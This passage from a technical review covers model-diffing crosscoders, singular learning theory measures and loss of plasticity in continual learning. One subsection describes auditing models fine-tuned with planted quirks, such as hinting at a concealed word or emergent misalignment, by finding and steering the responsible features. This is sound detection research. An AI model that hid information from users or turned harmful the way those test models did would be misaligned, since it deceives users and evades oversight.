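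Even the better crosscoder misses some of what changed. With all its features included, it closed 78% of the gap at the start of replies but only 59% over full replies. Over full replies, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct was at least as informative as the part it did reconstruct. The method also cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing feature that now responds to different inputs, a problem Minder and colleagues leave open.

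### Features that change after accuracy levels off

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining instead of across a single update. They studied subject-verb agreement in three open models with about a billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM). For each model, they picked checkpoints where accuracy or the middle layer's activations changed markedly, and trained crosscoders on two or three of them at a time.

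The length ratio covers every feature in the dictionary, including those that have nothing to do with grammar. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken if they switched the feature off. They did this separately for each checkpoint and then divided by the total:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| over all checkpoints.

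A feature with shares of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33 matters equally throughout, while one with 0, 0, 1 matters only at the end.

Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. It then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion tokens. At 1 billion tokens, some of the important features responded to fragments of words, such as "-ans" in "vans". At 4 billion, one responded to plural nouns for people. By the end, there were features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". The last two checkpoints shared most of their important features, consistent with their equal accuracy, but some features mattered almost only at one of them.

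OLMo's activations also kept changing from 33 billion to 3 trillion training tokens, while its accuracy mostly stayed flat. BLOOM, a multilingual model, performed about equally well on agreement at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but the later checkpoint shared many more features across languages, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others, perhaps because their agreement rules are more complex.

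These results are good evidence that a flat score can coincide with internal change, but weaker evidence about which features are new. Bayazit and colleagues describe a loss with the L1 penalty, so complete shrinkage and latent decoupling could have affected their crosscoders. Their measure of effect does not solve this problem, because if the penalty has shrunk a feature's length to zero at one checkpoint, switching the feature off there does not change the reconstruction, and its estimated effect is also zero. They also approximated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature, and they acknowledge that naming features involves subjective judgement. A finer behavioural test, based on the probabilities of the two verbs, might also have shown a change where accuracy did not.

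Comparing checkpoints of models this size takes a modest amount of computing time. Bayazit and colleagues estimate six hours on one high-end graphics processor for two checkpoints and twelve for three. They expect difficulties comparing many checkpoints of models above 7 billion parameters.

### Small updates and unrelated models

Many updates are narrow, and crosscoders tend to overlook them. Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature that accounts for 0.1% of the squared size of the activations. That feature may account for most of the difference between the models, but leaving it out of the dictionary adds very little to the reconstruction error, so training fills the dictionary's limited places with common features that both models share.

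Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss for the difference itself:

‖(a₂ − a₁) − Σ fᵢ(vᵢ − uᵢ)‖².

The sum includes only the 80% of the dictionary they reserved for features specific to one model, so the shared features cannot account for the difference. They also added each model's replies to general prompts to the training text, so the effects of fine-tuning appear in it more often.

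Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that other researchers had given a known peculiarity. Some treated a false fact as true, one gave hints about a word it was trained to conceal, one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one area leads to harmful behaviour in others. For each model, they took the three features with the most extreme length ratios. They then steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, as the model wrote, and checked whether the peculiar behaviour grew or faded. The new method found a feature that changed the behaviour in all ten models. An earlier variant with designated shared features succeeded in six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder in four, although the paper's list for one of its settings includes five.

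One of the false facts was that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes. When Kassem and colleagues added the corresponding direction to the original model, which had not had this training, its output also endorsed the claim. The original model could already respond to that direction, so calling the feature "new" would overstate what fine-tuning had done.

As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy of itself. All the length ratios fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find a difference where none existed. This test is easy to pass because the two sets of activations are the same. A harder control would use a copy that had received some ordinary further training, as in the noise floor for similarity scores. The researchers also knew each model's peculiarity when they judged whether a feature had captured it, but a developer looking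 for an unknown change would not.

An organisation that switches to another developer's model has a different problem, because the two models may have different layer sizes and split text into different tokens. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) aligned the tokens by meaning and divided the dictionary in advance into features for one model, features for the other and shared features. They compared Llama 3.1 with Qwen3, both with about 8 billion parameters, and set aside 5% of the dictionary for each. Adding one of Qwen's features made the model's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and subtracting it made them abandon those positions. A Llama feature made that model assert American superiority. Earlier research had led them to look for political features, but in a second comparison they also found an unexpected feature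 that controlled whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused requests on copyright grounds.

Most of the features that the method assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In a simulation with known differences, it found more of them than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. The Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all three training runs with different seeds, but the American feature and the narrower Chinese political features appeared in only two. In early trials, the method also had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison most developers need. "Exclusive" here refers only to the representation, so Llama may well have the concept of alignment with the party without a matching direction.

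Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using crosscoders to screen for changes, then checking the results with steering and behavioural tests. Once a feature has passed those checks, a developer could build a probe to track it through later updates, refitting the probe whenever its score falls. This depends on keeping the probe out of the training objective, because Fel and colleagues found that a probe used as a training target can stop measuring what it measured before.

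## The view that structure is the shape of the loss around the weights

Probes and crosscoders are applied to a model's activations. Some researchers study the weights instead, although the first section showed that the distance between two weight settings can be meaningless. They ask how many settings near the current one would perform almost as well. Network A has four weights, but rescaling a unit changes no output, so the outputs depend on only two products of weights, one for each unit. Small changes to the weights can therefore affect the loss in only two independent ways.

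Researchers in developmental interpretability study networks in training using singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models whose parameters can vary without changing the output. Their central claim is that a network's internal organisation shows in how freely its weights can move. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains that some changes to the weights don't affect the outputs at all, while coordinated changes elsewhere can cancel the effects of others. Which changes are free depends on the algorithm the network uses, so a new algorithm should alter this freedom even if the loss stays the same.

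### How fast the good region shrinks

Suppose the loss L has a local minimum at the weights w\*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher than at w\*. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number. In simple cases m is 1 and the logarithm drops out. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is unrelated to the penalty strength λ in crosscoders.

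With a single weight, the volume is a width. If the loss is w², the good settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so the width is 2ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4.

| Permitted increase in loss | Width for w² | Width for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

The LLC measures how fast the width shrinks as the loss threshold falls, not the width at any one threshold. A loss of 100w² has a tenth of the width of w² at every threshold, but its width shrinks at the same rate, so both have an LLC of 1/2. For this reason, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a valley.

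When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the LLC is the sum of the weights' contributions. A weight with a squared term contributes 1/2, one with a fourth-power term contributes 1/4, and an unused weight contributes nothing. The LLC therefore resembles half the number of weights that the data pin down. If Network A fits its data perfectly and the data include positive and negative inputs, its LLC under squared error is 1 rather than 2, because the data constrain only two directions. Network B has the same LLC. More generally, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof by Lau and co-workers that the LLC is the same under any smooth and smoothly reversible change of coordinates near w\*. The LLC therefore passes the invariance test that weight distance failed. But it is one number for the whole network, and two different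 mechanisms that constrain the weights equally have the same LLC.

The theory also gives a reason to expect learning in stages. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every weight setting and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. According to a formula of Watanabe's, after n examples it mostly favours the region with the lowest value of

n·L + λ·log n,

leaving out smaller terms. Suppose a simple solution has an LLC of 10 and a complex one has an LLC of 30, but the complex one's loss is lower by 0.01. The learner prefers the simple solution up to about 20,000 examples and then switches to the complex one. The preferred solution changes abruptly, although nothing in the data has changed except its amount.

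### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and co-workers devised an estimator that instead samples weight settings around a checkpoint w\* and compares losses:

estimated LLC = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*).

The sampler favours settings with low loss that are close to the checkpoint. It draws w with probability proportional to

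exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²).

Here β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and γ controls how strongly it is pulled back toward the checkpoint. If many nearby weight settings work well, the samples' average loss stays low, and so does the estimate. For a single weight with γ = 0, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴, so the estimator returns exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

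The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step, it moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss, pulls them partway back to the checkpoint, and adds random noise. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes a variant for language models that adapts the step size to each weight.

For a small language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps from every checkpoint, which took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor for the whole training run. With fewer chains, a run took about two hours on Google's TPU chips. They report that the estimate explodes if the steps down the gradient are too large, and doesn't settle before the chain ends if they are too small. If the tether is too weak, the chain can move away to a better solution. To catch these failures, they searched over combinations of settings and plotted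 the running estimate for each chain. They also checked earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used the estimator to track two transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context. Each of its inputs was a series of number pairs that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the model had to predict the next value.

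To find the stages, they smoothed the LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and put a boundary wherever the curve was nearly flat. They looked for changes in behaviour and structure only after setting these boundaries.

| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learned common three- and four-token sequences and began to use token positions |
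| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token strengthened |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and the model began learning from context |
| Language | from 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to infer the rule from the context |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Became worse on unusually large inputs, while many normalisation weights fell to zero |
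| Regression | from 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

The regression model's loss curve clearly shows the first two boundaries, but the later boundaries and the language model's boundaries are not obvious from the loss. In the language model's third stage, the LLC fell as the previous-token heads strengthened. Hoogland and colleagues could not explain the fall, suggesting only that it may involve interaction between heads.

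The regression model's third and fourth stages are a stronger example of a change that an average hides. Its performance on typical inputs kept improving while its LLC fell considerably. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the zeroed weights explain part of the fall, because they make the output insensitive to many other parameters. The model was also losing accuracy on unusually large inputs. A stress test with such inputs also detects this loss, but someone would have to think of running it, whereas measuring the LLC doesn't require choosing a behaviour to test.

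The stages were fairly reproducible. In five runs with different random seeds, the language model always went through the first four stages, though its last stage split further in three of them, and the regression model always went through all five. Measures of curvature, based on the second derivatives of the regression model's loss, showed only one of its four boundaries, so they were a poor substitute for the LLC. However, the positions of the boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for "flat". The match between the stages and changes in the models is also only a correlation. Hoogland and colleagues say it is still unknown whether changes in the LLC cause changes in structure, and they expect only large changes to show up in the LLC curve.

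### How each component responds to the data

A fall in the LLC of the whole network doesn't show which part changed. *Structural Inference* (Baker et al., 2025) addresses this with susceptibilities, which in physics measure how a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. In a network, a susceptibility measures how one component C, such as an attention head, responds to a small shift in the training data towards one token y in its context x.

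The researcher doesn't need to retrain anything to estimate it. Let φ be the amount by which a variation in C's weights raises the overall loss L, and let ℓ be the loss on the chosen token. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where the covariance is over sampled weights near the checkpoint. Suppose one variation of a head raises the overall loss by 0.1 and the token's loss by 0.5, and another raises them by 0.3 and 1.1. The differences ℓ − L rise by 0.4 and 0.8, so the covariance is 0.02 and χ is −0.02. Damage to the head hurts this token more than most, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive χ suggests that the head works against the token.

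In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used these values to map how the same 3-million-parameter language model developed. The model has 16 heads, so each token in context becomes a point with 16 coordinates. They flattened these points with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and coloured them by kind of token. At step 900, the map was a thin strip in which the kinds of token were largely mixed, and a single direction accounted for 98.8% of the variation. By the end of training, the kinds had separated into bands. The strip also thickened as the induction heads formed, because repeated sequences moved away from other tokens.

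The maps also showed a group of spaces and line breaks separating from the other tokens. Wang and colleagues call this group the "spacing fin" and connect it to a previously unnoticed structure for counting such tokens. Maps of three more training runs were similar. UMAP can distort large distances and densities, so the researchers relied on large-scale patterns and checked them against average susceptibilities. Spacing may be important partly because the model has a small vocabulary, in which a space is often a separate token.

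Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, avoided the problem of distorted maps by grouping the points before flattening them. Using 780,000 tokens in context, they found 510 interpretable groups in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. One group consisted of exponents in mathematical expressions, and another of words such as "thus" and "therefore". Half of the groups matched a feature in sparse autoencoders trained on the larger Pythia-70M. This agreement is useful because the two methods start from different measurements, but the other half of the groups lack such a check. The groups also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

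### Changing the data to change the structure

If susceptibilities measure how structure responds to data, a researcher should be able to work backwards from a desired structure to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They put the susceptibilities into a matrix χ with one row per structural quantity and one column per training example. A small change dh in the weights on the examples changes the structural quantities by dμ = χ·dh, so the smallest change in the data that achieves a target dμ is

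dh = χ⁺·dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. For instance, if extra weight on one example raises a quantity by 2 per unit and extra weight on another raises it by 1, the smallest way to raise the quantity by 5 is to add 2 units to the first and 1 to the second.

They first tried to control the formation of induction heads in the small language model. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, then retrained the model with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four seeds for each. At 0, induction heads almost never formed. At 2 and 4, they formed earlier and more strongly, and models trained at 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two. This result is not very surprising, since the chosen tokens were largely repeated sequences, and anyone who knew what induction heads do could have guessed the effect of reweighting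 them.

Their second experiment is harder to explain away. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, but left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order. A model could then get every training example right by checking the nesting or merely by counting. The left-out strings show which rule it learned, because only a model that checks nesting rejects them. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other, generated more strings of those kinds, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data:

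| Training data | Average accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra strings meant to make nesting costlier | 0.004 |
| Extra strings meant to make counting costlier | 0.497 |

Both rules still classified every training example correctly, so training accuracy could not have guided this choice. One of the two interventions worked, but not for the expected reason. The strings that should have raised the LLC of the counting solution instead lowered the LLC of both solutions, the nesting solution's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for an approximation that holds only for small ones.

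*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar prediction outside language. A transformer learned to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities indicated that sparser grids would make the path rule easier to learn, and models trained on more of those grids did learn it faster. In a second network, which simulated colliding grains, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions.

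In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied patterning to a practical task, the training of a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train a chatbot on the scores. Such models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues reweighted the training pairs for a model with 9 billion parameters. This raised its accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the better answer has the plainer style, but lowered it from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer has the richer style. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The same weights on the training pairs also worked for models with 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family. However, the target quantities were losses on parts of the benchmark that also supplied these results, so the experiment is better evidence that susceptibilities can guide the choice of data than that they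 measure internal structure.

### A comparison with ablation in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether the geometry of the loss agrees with ablation results. They studied all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B on the task of predicting the correct closing bracket. They first used only interventions and probes to identify 26 of the model's 144 heads and feed-forward blocks as the circuit for this task, then measured the loss around each component's weights.

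Ji and colleagues' most damaging finding was that SGLD, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. A tether to the checkpoint strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the result. They therefore drew small random changes to one component at a time and kept the samples within a region where predictions stayed nearly the same.

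Inside that region, the loss was almost exactly a parabola, and its curvature accounted for nearly the whole LLC estimate. They also calculated the curvature's contribution at temperatures outside the range where they could sample reliably. It never reached a fixed value, and between two of their settings it rose about fifteenfold as the temperature fell a hundredfold. In the one-weight examples above, however, the estimate is the same at every temperature.

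Changes in a component's total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints tracked changes in the effect of removing it, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. But they correlated almost as well (0.50) with changes in the median ablation effect across the model, so total curvature mostly followed a trend that all the components shared. A count of strongly constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it hardly tracked the growing effects of the 26 circuit components (0.09). At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate ranked the components much as ablation did on artificial brackets (0.64), but not on brackets in natural text (0.16).

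In one result, the standard sampler's estimates tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket (correlation 0.46), while none of the local measures did. The sampler may therefore detect something useful even when it does not measure the LLC as the theory defines it.

### Whether the theory applies to trained networks

The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum, and a checkpoint taken during training is rarely at one. With a loss of w² and a checkpoint at w = 1, an untethered sampler drifts towards zero, where the loss is lower, and the estimate becomes negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Hoogland and colleagues report that a strong enough tether gives stable estimates throughout training. They also cite Lau and co-workers, who recovered the correct coefficient from weights found by ordinary training, and Chen and co-workers, who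 obtained sensible values far from any minimum. These results are experimental and no theory explains them, which Hoogland and colleagues call an open problem. Ji and colleagues avoid the difficulty by measuring how far a change in the weights moves the predictions away from the checkpoint's own, which makes every checkpoint a minimum by construction. Their measure then describes how tightly the weights fix the current predictions, whether or not those predictions are good.

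Sampler settings are a more serious problem in large models than in small ones, where proponents can point to the calibration checks and to stages that recur across seeds. They can also argue that the curve's shape matters more than its height, since they apply the same settings to every checkpoint. Barez and colleagues cite evidence from Lau and co-workers that the LLC can distinguish models trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar. None of this counters the evidence from Pythia-1B that the samples leave the region they are meant to describe. Anyone who estimates an LLC for a large model should check how far the samples moved the model's predictions.

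Developers also don't train networks by Bayesian updating. Hitchcock and colleagues reply that they use a Bayesian model only locally, to study the weights around a checkpoint. That justifies the LLC and susceptibilities as measurements, but patterning also needs gradient training to prefer the solutions that a Bayesian learner would prefer. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that this is a hypothesis. The bracket experiment supports it, as does work by Chen and co-workers on small autoencoders, where Bayesian inference and gradient training both switched rapidly between solutions. The falling LLC in Hoogland's two transformers fits the hypothesis less well, because in the standard account the LLC rises as the loss falls. Watanabe's formula allows the LLC to fall at constant loss, but nobody has yet worked out a full theory of the stages in which it falls.

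## The view that what counts is the ability to keep learning

The LLC describes how freely the weights can move without raising the loss on data the network already handles. Researchers who study continual learning care more about what happens when the data change. They judge a network by its plasticity, its ability to learn new things, which can decline without lowering its score on the current task.

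In the section on behavioural tests, one training step towards a target of 7 moved the output of Network A from 8 to 7.80, and that of an equivalent rescaled version to 7.35. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, turn this kind of difference into a measure of trainability, the k-step gain:

gain = (L₀ − Lₖ) / L₀,

where L₀ is the loss on the new task before training and Lₖ is the average loss after k training steps. Half the squared error starts at 0.5 for both versions of Network A and falls to 0.32 in one and 0.06 in the other, so their one-step gains are 36% and 88%. Dividing by L₀ makes the comparison fairer to a checkpoint that is already good at the new task and has little left to gain. Other researchers measure plasticity by the speed of learning, by the error after a fixed amount of training, or by comparison with a freshly initialised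 network.

### Two thousand small tasks

The founding evidence comes from *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which was first released in 2023. A related paper followed in Nature in 2024. The researchers turned ImageNet into a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each requiring a network to tell two kinds of object apart. For each task, they trained the network with 250 passes through 1,200 images and tested it on 200 others. They reset the output layer between tasks but kept the other weights. Because they chose each pair of classes at random, later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones.

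Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear classifier. It often rose over the first few tasks before falling, and a larger step size made it fall sooner. The decline was visible only because the researchers kept training the network on new tasks. Retesting it on a task it had just learned would not have shown how badly it would learn the next one.

Dohare and colleagues then tested more conditions, using problems that take less computation. In permuted MNIST, every task uses the same 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a new way. Networks with 100 to 10,000 units per layer all lost some plasticity, the smaller ones most. In slowly changing regression, the network predicts a number from a string of bits, some of which flip only occasionally. Networks lost plasticity on this problem with each of six activation functions.

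The learning procedure was the same from the first task to the last, so Dohare and colleagues reasoned that the cause of the decline had to lie in the weights the network carried over. They found that during the decline on permuted MNIST, the weights grew, the effective rank of the representations fell, and more units died, up to a quarter of them after 800 tasks. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the loss of plasticity, as did shrinking the weights and adding a little noise, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, and the widely used Adam optimiser worsened it. Their own remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units. It appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely, although a reset can destroy features that the network still needs.

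### What the diagnostics measure

A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every input. Its slope is then zero too, so training doesn't correct its incoming weights, and it usually stays dead until its inputs change. Researchers also count nearly dead units. Following Sokar and co-workers, they divide each unit's average activation by the average for its layer and call the unit dormant if the result is below a threshold. If four units have average activations of 2, 1, 0.99 and 0.01, the layer average is 1, so with a threshold of 0.1 only the last unit is dormant. The dormant fraction is 25% and the active fraction is 75%.

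Effective rank estimates how many directions a representation really uses. The researcher computes the singular values of the representation matrix, divides each by their total to get p₁, p₂ and so on, and calculates

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The effective rank is 4 if four normalised singular values are all .25, but about 1.18 if they are .97, .01, .01 and .01. In the second case, most units are close to redundant, which limits the solutions the network can reach immediately on a new task. Dohare and colleagues suggest that the network starts each new task with a representation of slightly lower rank than it had at the start of the previous one.

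Papers use "rank" for several calculations. *Plasticine*, a toolkit for plasticity research in reinforcement learning by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), also includes the number of singular values needed to exceed 99% of their total, which is 4 for both examples. Wang and colleagues square the singular values first, which gives 4 for the first example and 1 for the second. Yuan and colleagues describe how to measure plasticity as an open question and track several indicators at once.

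The weight norm is simpler and measures the overall size of the weights. Because gradients contain products of weights, large weights can make training unstable. But size alone is a poor guide in Network A, where the rescaled version learned faster than the original despite its larger average absolute weight (3.25 versus 2.5).

Curvature rank is the number of directions in weight space along which the loss on a new task curves noticeably. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) count how many directions account for 99% of the curvature at the start of each task. A network with 100,000 weights has a Hessian with ten billion entries, so they estimate the count from the gradients of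 individual examples.

Flat directions could matter because training corrects errors along them slowly. In a simplified network whose output depends linearly on its weights, trained with squared error and step size η, k training steps multiply the error along a direction of curvature λ by (1 − ηλ)ᵏ. If η is 0.01 and k is 100, almost none of the error remains when λ is 10, but 99% remains when λ is 0.01. If the new task requires a correction along the flat direction, the network will make very little of it in those 100 steps. The flatness that singular learning theory associates with simpler solutions can therefore slow learning on the next task.

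### Correlations that change sign

A quantity that explains loss of plasticity should be related to it in the same way across settings. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether four candidates meet this requirement: weight norm, the rank of the weights, the rank of the features and the number of inactive units. They trained 128 reinforcement-learning agents on tasks built from image classification. Every 5,000 steps, they copied each agent's network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps on each of ten random functions. A higher final loss meant that the network had less plasticity left.

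Each of the four quantities correlated positively with plasticity in one setting and negatively in another. For instance, larger weights accompanied greater loss of plasticity when the agents saw small colour photographs, but slightly less loss when they saw handwritten digits. Most of the correlations were weak, and many settings showed none. Lyle and colleagues conclude that none of the four is the single cause. These results do not rule out a more limited role, since a quantity could contribute in one setting and have its effect masked in another.

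Lewandowski and colleagues found counterexamples by changing only the activation function. They trained networks to memorise labels for 1,280 handwritten digits and reshuffled the labels for each task. Networks with tanh units kept learning even though the rank of their representations fell. Networks with leaky ReLU units, which let through a fraction of negative inputs, stopped learning well even though their weight updates were getting larger. The researchers then added a term to the loss that kept the feature rank high. Both the rank and the error rose between the fifth and tenth tasks.

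More recent evidence also counts against weight norm. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) compared eight training methods on a task in which an image classifier has to learn a growing number of classes. The methods that left more dormant units tended to end with smaller weights (rank correlation −0.95). They explain that a dormant unit receives no gradient, so weight decay shrinks its weights unopposed. Effective rank did better on continual ImageNet, where it ended at 92 under ordinary training and at 257 to 333 under the methods that combined batch normalisation with L2 regularisation. But it did not separate the methods at all on the task with a growing number of classes.

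### Vanishing curvature and unbalanced units

Curvature tracked loss of plasticity more consistently than the earlier candidates did. Across four benchmarks, Lewandowski and colleagues found that curvature rank at the start of a task fell when networks lost plasticity and stayed roughly constant when they did not.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) make a stronger causal claim in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. In one network trained normally on continual ImageNet, the loss curved in many directions at the start of task 50, but noticeably in only a few at the start of task 300. They say this collapse precedes the failure to learn, but the interval is short, because they measure curvature at the start of a task and accuracy after training on it.

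To test the explanation, they tried to prevent the collapse. In a common approximation, the rank of a layer's curvature is the rank of its inputs multiplied by the rank of the gradients at its outputs. They therefore rewarded a high effective rank in the representations and added L2 regularisation. The combination preserved plasticity on three image benchmarks and a simulated walking task. Rewarding effective rank alone failed on all four, while L2 regularisation alone worked on most but failed on continual ImageNet. These results suggest that a fall in effective rank does not by itself explain the loss of plasticity. The evidence that curvature is the cause is weaker, because L2 regularisation changes much in a network besides curvature.

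Robine and colleagues again look at individual units, but treat constant activity as a problem as well as inactivity. A ReLU unit that is on for every input passes its sum through unchanged, so it adds no nonlinearity. Their diagnostic is the firing rate, the share of inputs for which a unit is on. Knowing whether a unit is on gives 1 bit of information about the input if the unit fires for half the inputs, but about 0.29 bits if it fires for 95%. The dormant fraction does not count units that are almost always on. On continual ImageNet, a method that resets dormant units nearly eliminated units that never fired, but it left many firing for 75–95% of inputs and did worse than the other remedies.

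Robine and colleagues also controlled the firing rate directly. After each batch, they raised a unit's input slightly if the unit had fired too rarely and lowered it if the unit had fired too often. With a target of 50%, the classifier with the growing set of classes did better than one they reinitialised before each new set. An Atari-playing agent with the same control scored best in four of six games and tied for best in the other two. On continual ImageNet, the control raised accuracy by about one percentage point. But those networks already had batch normalisation and L2 regularisation and showed no substantial loss of plasticity, so the gain is not evidence that the control remedies such a loss.

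### A checkpoint with high rank that cannot learn

These experiments leave open the possibility that a better-defined measure of rank or activity would work. Wang and colleagues prove that a high rank does not guarantee the ability to learn by constructing a high-rank checkpoint that cannot learn a particular task at all.

Suppose a network has 100 possible inputs and a hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. Each of the first 98 inputs activates a different unit, and the last two activate none. All the output weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. Its representation has an effective rank of 98 out of a possible 100, and 98 of its units are active. The new task is to output 1 for input 99, −1 for input 100 and 0 for the rest.

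The network is already right on the first 98 inputs, so they produce no correction. The last two produce errors, but training changes an output weight only if its unit is active, and no unit is active for these inputs. The hidden weights can't change either, because corrections reach them through output weights that are all zero. So the gain is zero after any number of steps. But a wide enough network with random hidden weights will very probably remove nearly all of the loss in one step, even if its output weights also start at zero.

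In a second construction, unlike the first, every input activates some units. The inputs form two classes of 50, and the network has to tell the classes apart. Up to a common scale, each unit outputs 1 for one input, 0 for the other 49 in the same class, and 0.02 for each of the 50 in the other class. Both classes then activate every unit by the same total amount, so they push each output weight equally in opposite directions and it stays at zero. The effective rank is 98.6. Every unit fires for 51 of the 100 inputs, so this checkpoint would also look nearly ideal if judged by firing rates.

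Wang and colleagues call their constructions stylised, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce either one exactly. The second also depends on computing each step from all the data. With small batches, the pushes would not cancel exactly, and the network could probably escape. But the argument still applies to real networks, because representation rank, dormancy and firing rates depend on the inputs and the checkpoint, not on the labels. The first network could quickly learn to output 1 for input 5, yet its rank at the checkpoint would still be 98. When two tasks use the same inputs, no measure that ignores the labels can distinguish a task the checkpoint can learn from one it can't.

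### Scoring the gradient on the new task

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses the labels. Optimisation readiness is the product of two numbers:

gradient strength = ‖g‖² / L

gradient reliability = ‖g‖² / (average of ‖ĝ‖² over batches).

Here L is the loss on the new task, g is its gradient over all the data, and ĝ is the gradient computed from one small batch. Strength measures how large the correction is relative to the remaining loss. For the two versions of Network A, it is 20/0.5 = 40 and 65/0.5 = 130, so the faster learner has the higher strength. Reliability measures how well the batches agree. If a network had one weight, and its batch gradient were 3 half the time and −1 the other half, the average gradient would be 1 and the average squared gradient would be 5, so reliability would be 0.2. If every batch gradient were 1, reliability would be 1.

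They prove that the expected gain from one step is at least a certain multiple of optimisation readiness if the gradient doesn't change too abruptly and the step is small enough. This lower bound doesn't guarantee that the measure ranks checkpoints correctly, so they also tested the ranking. They trained 20 networks on each of two problems, saved checkpoints during training, and measured how much each checkpoint gained on separate tasks. For every pair of checkpoints, they then checked whether a diagnostic favoured the one that gained more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

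| Diagnostic | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Permuted MNIST, 1 step | Permuted MNIST, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
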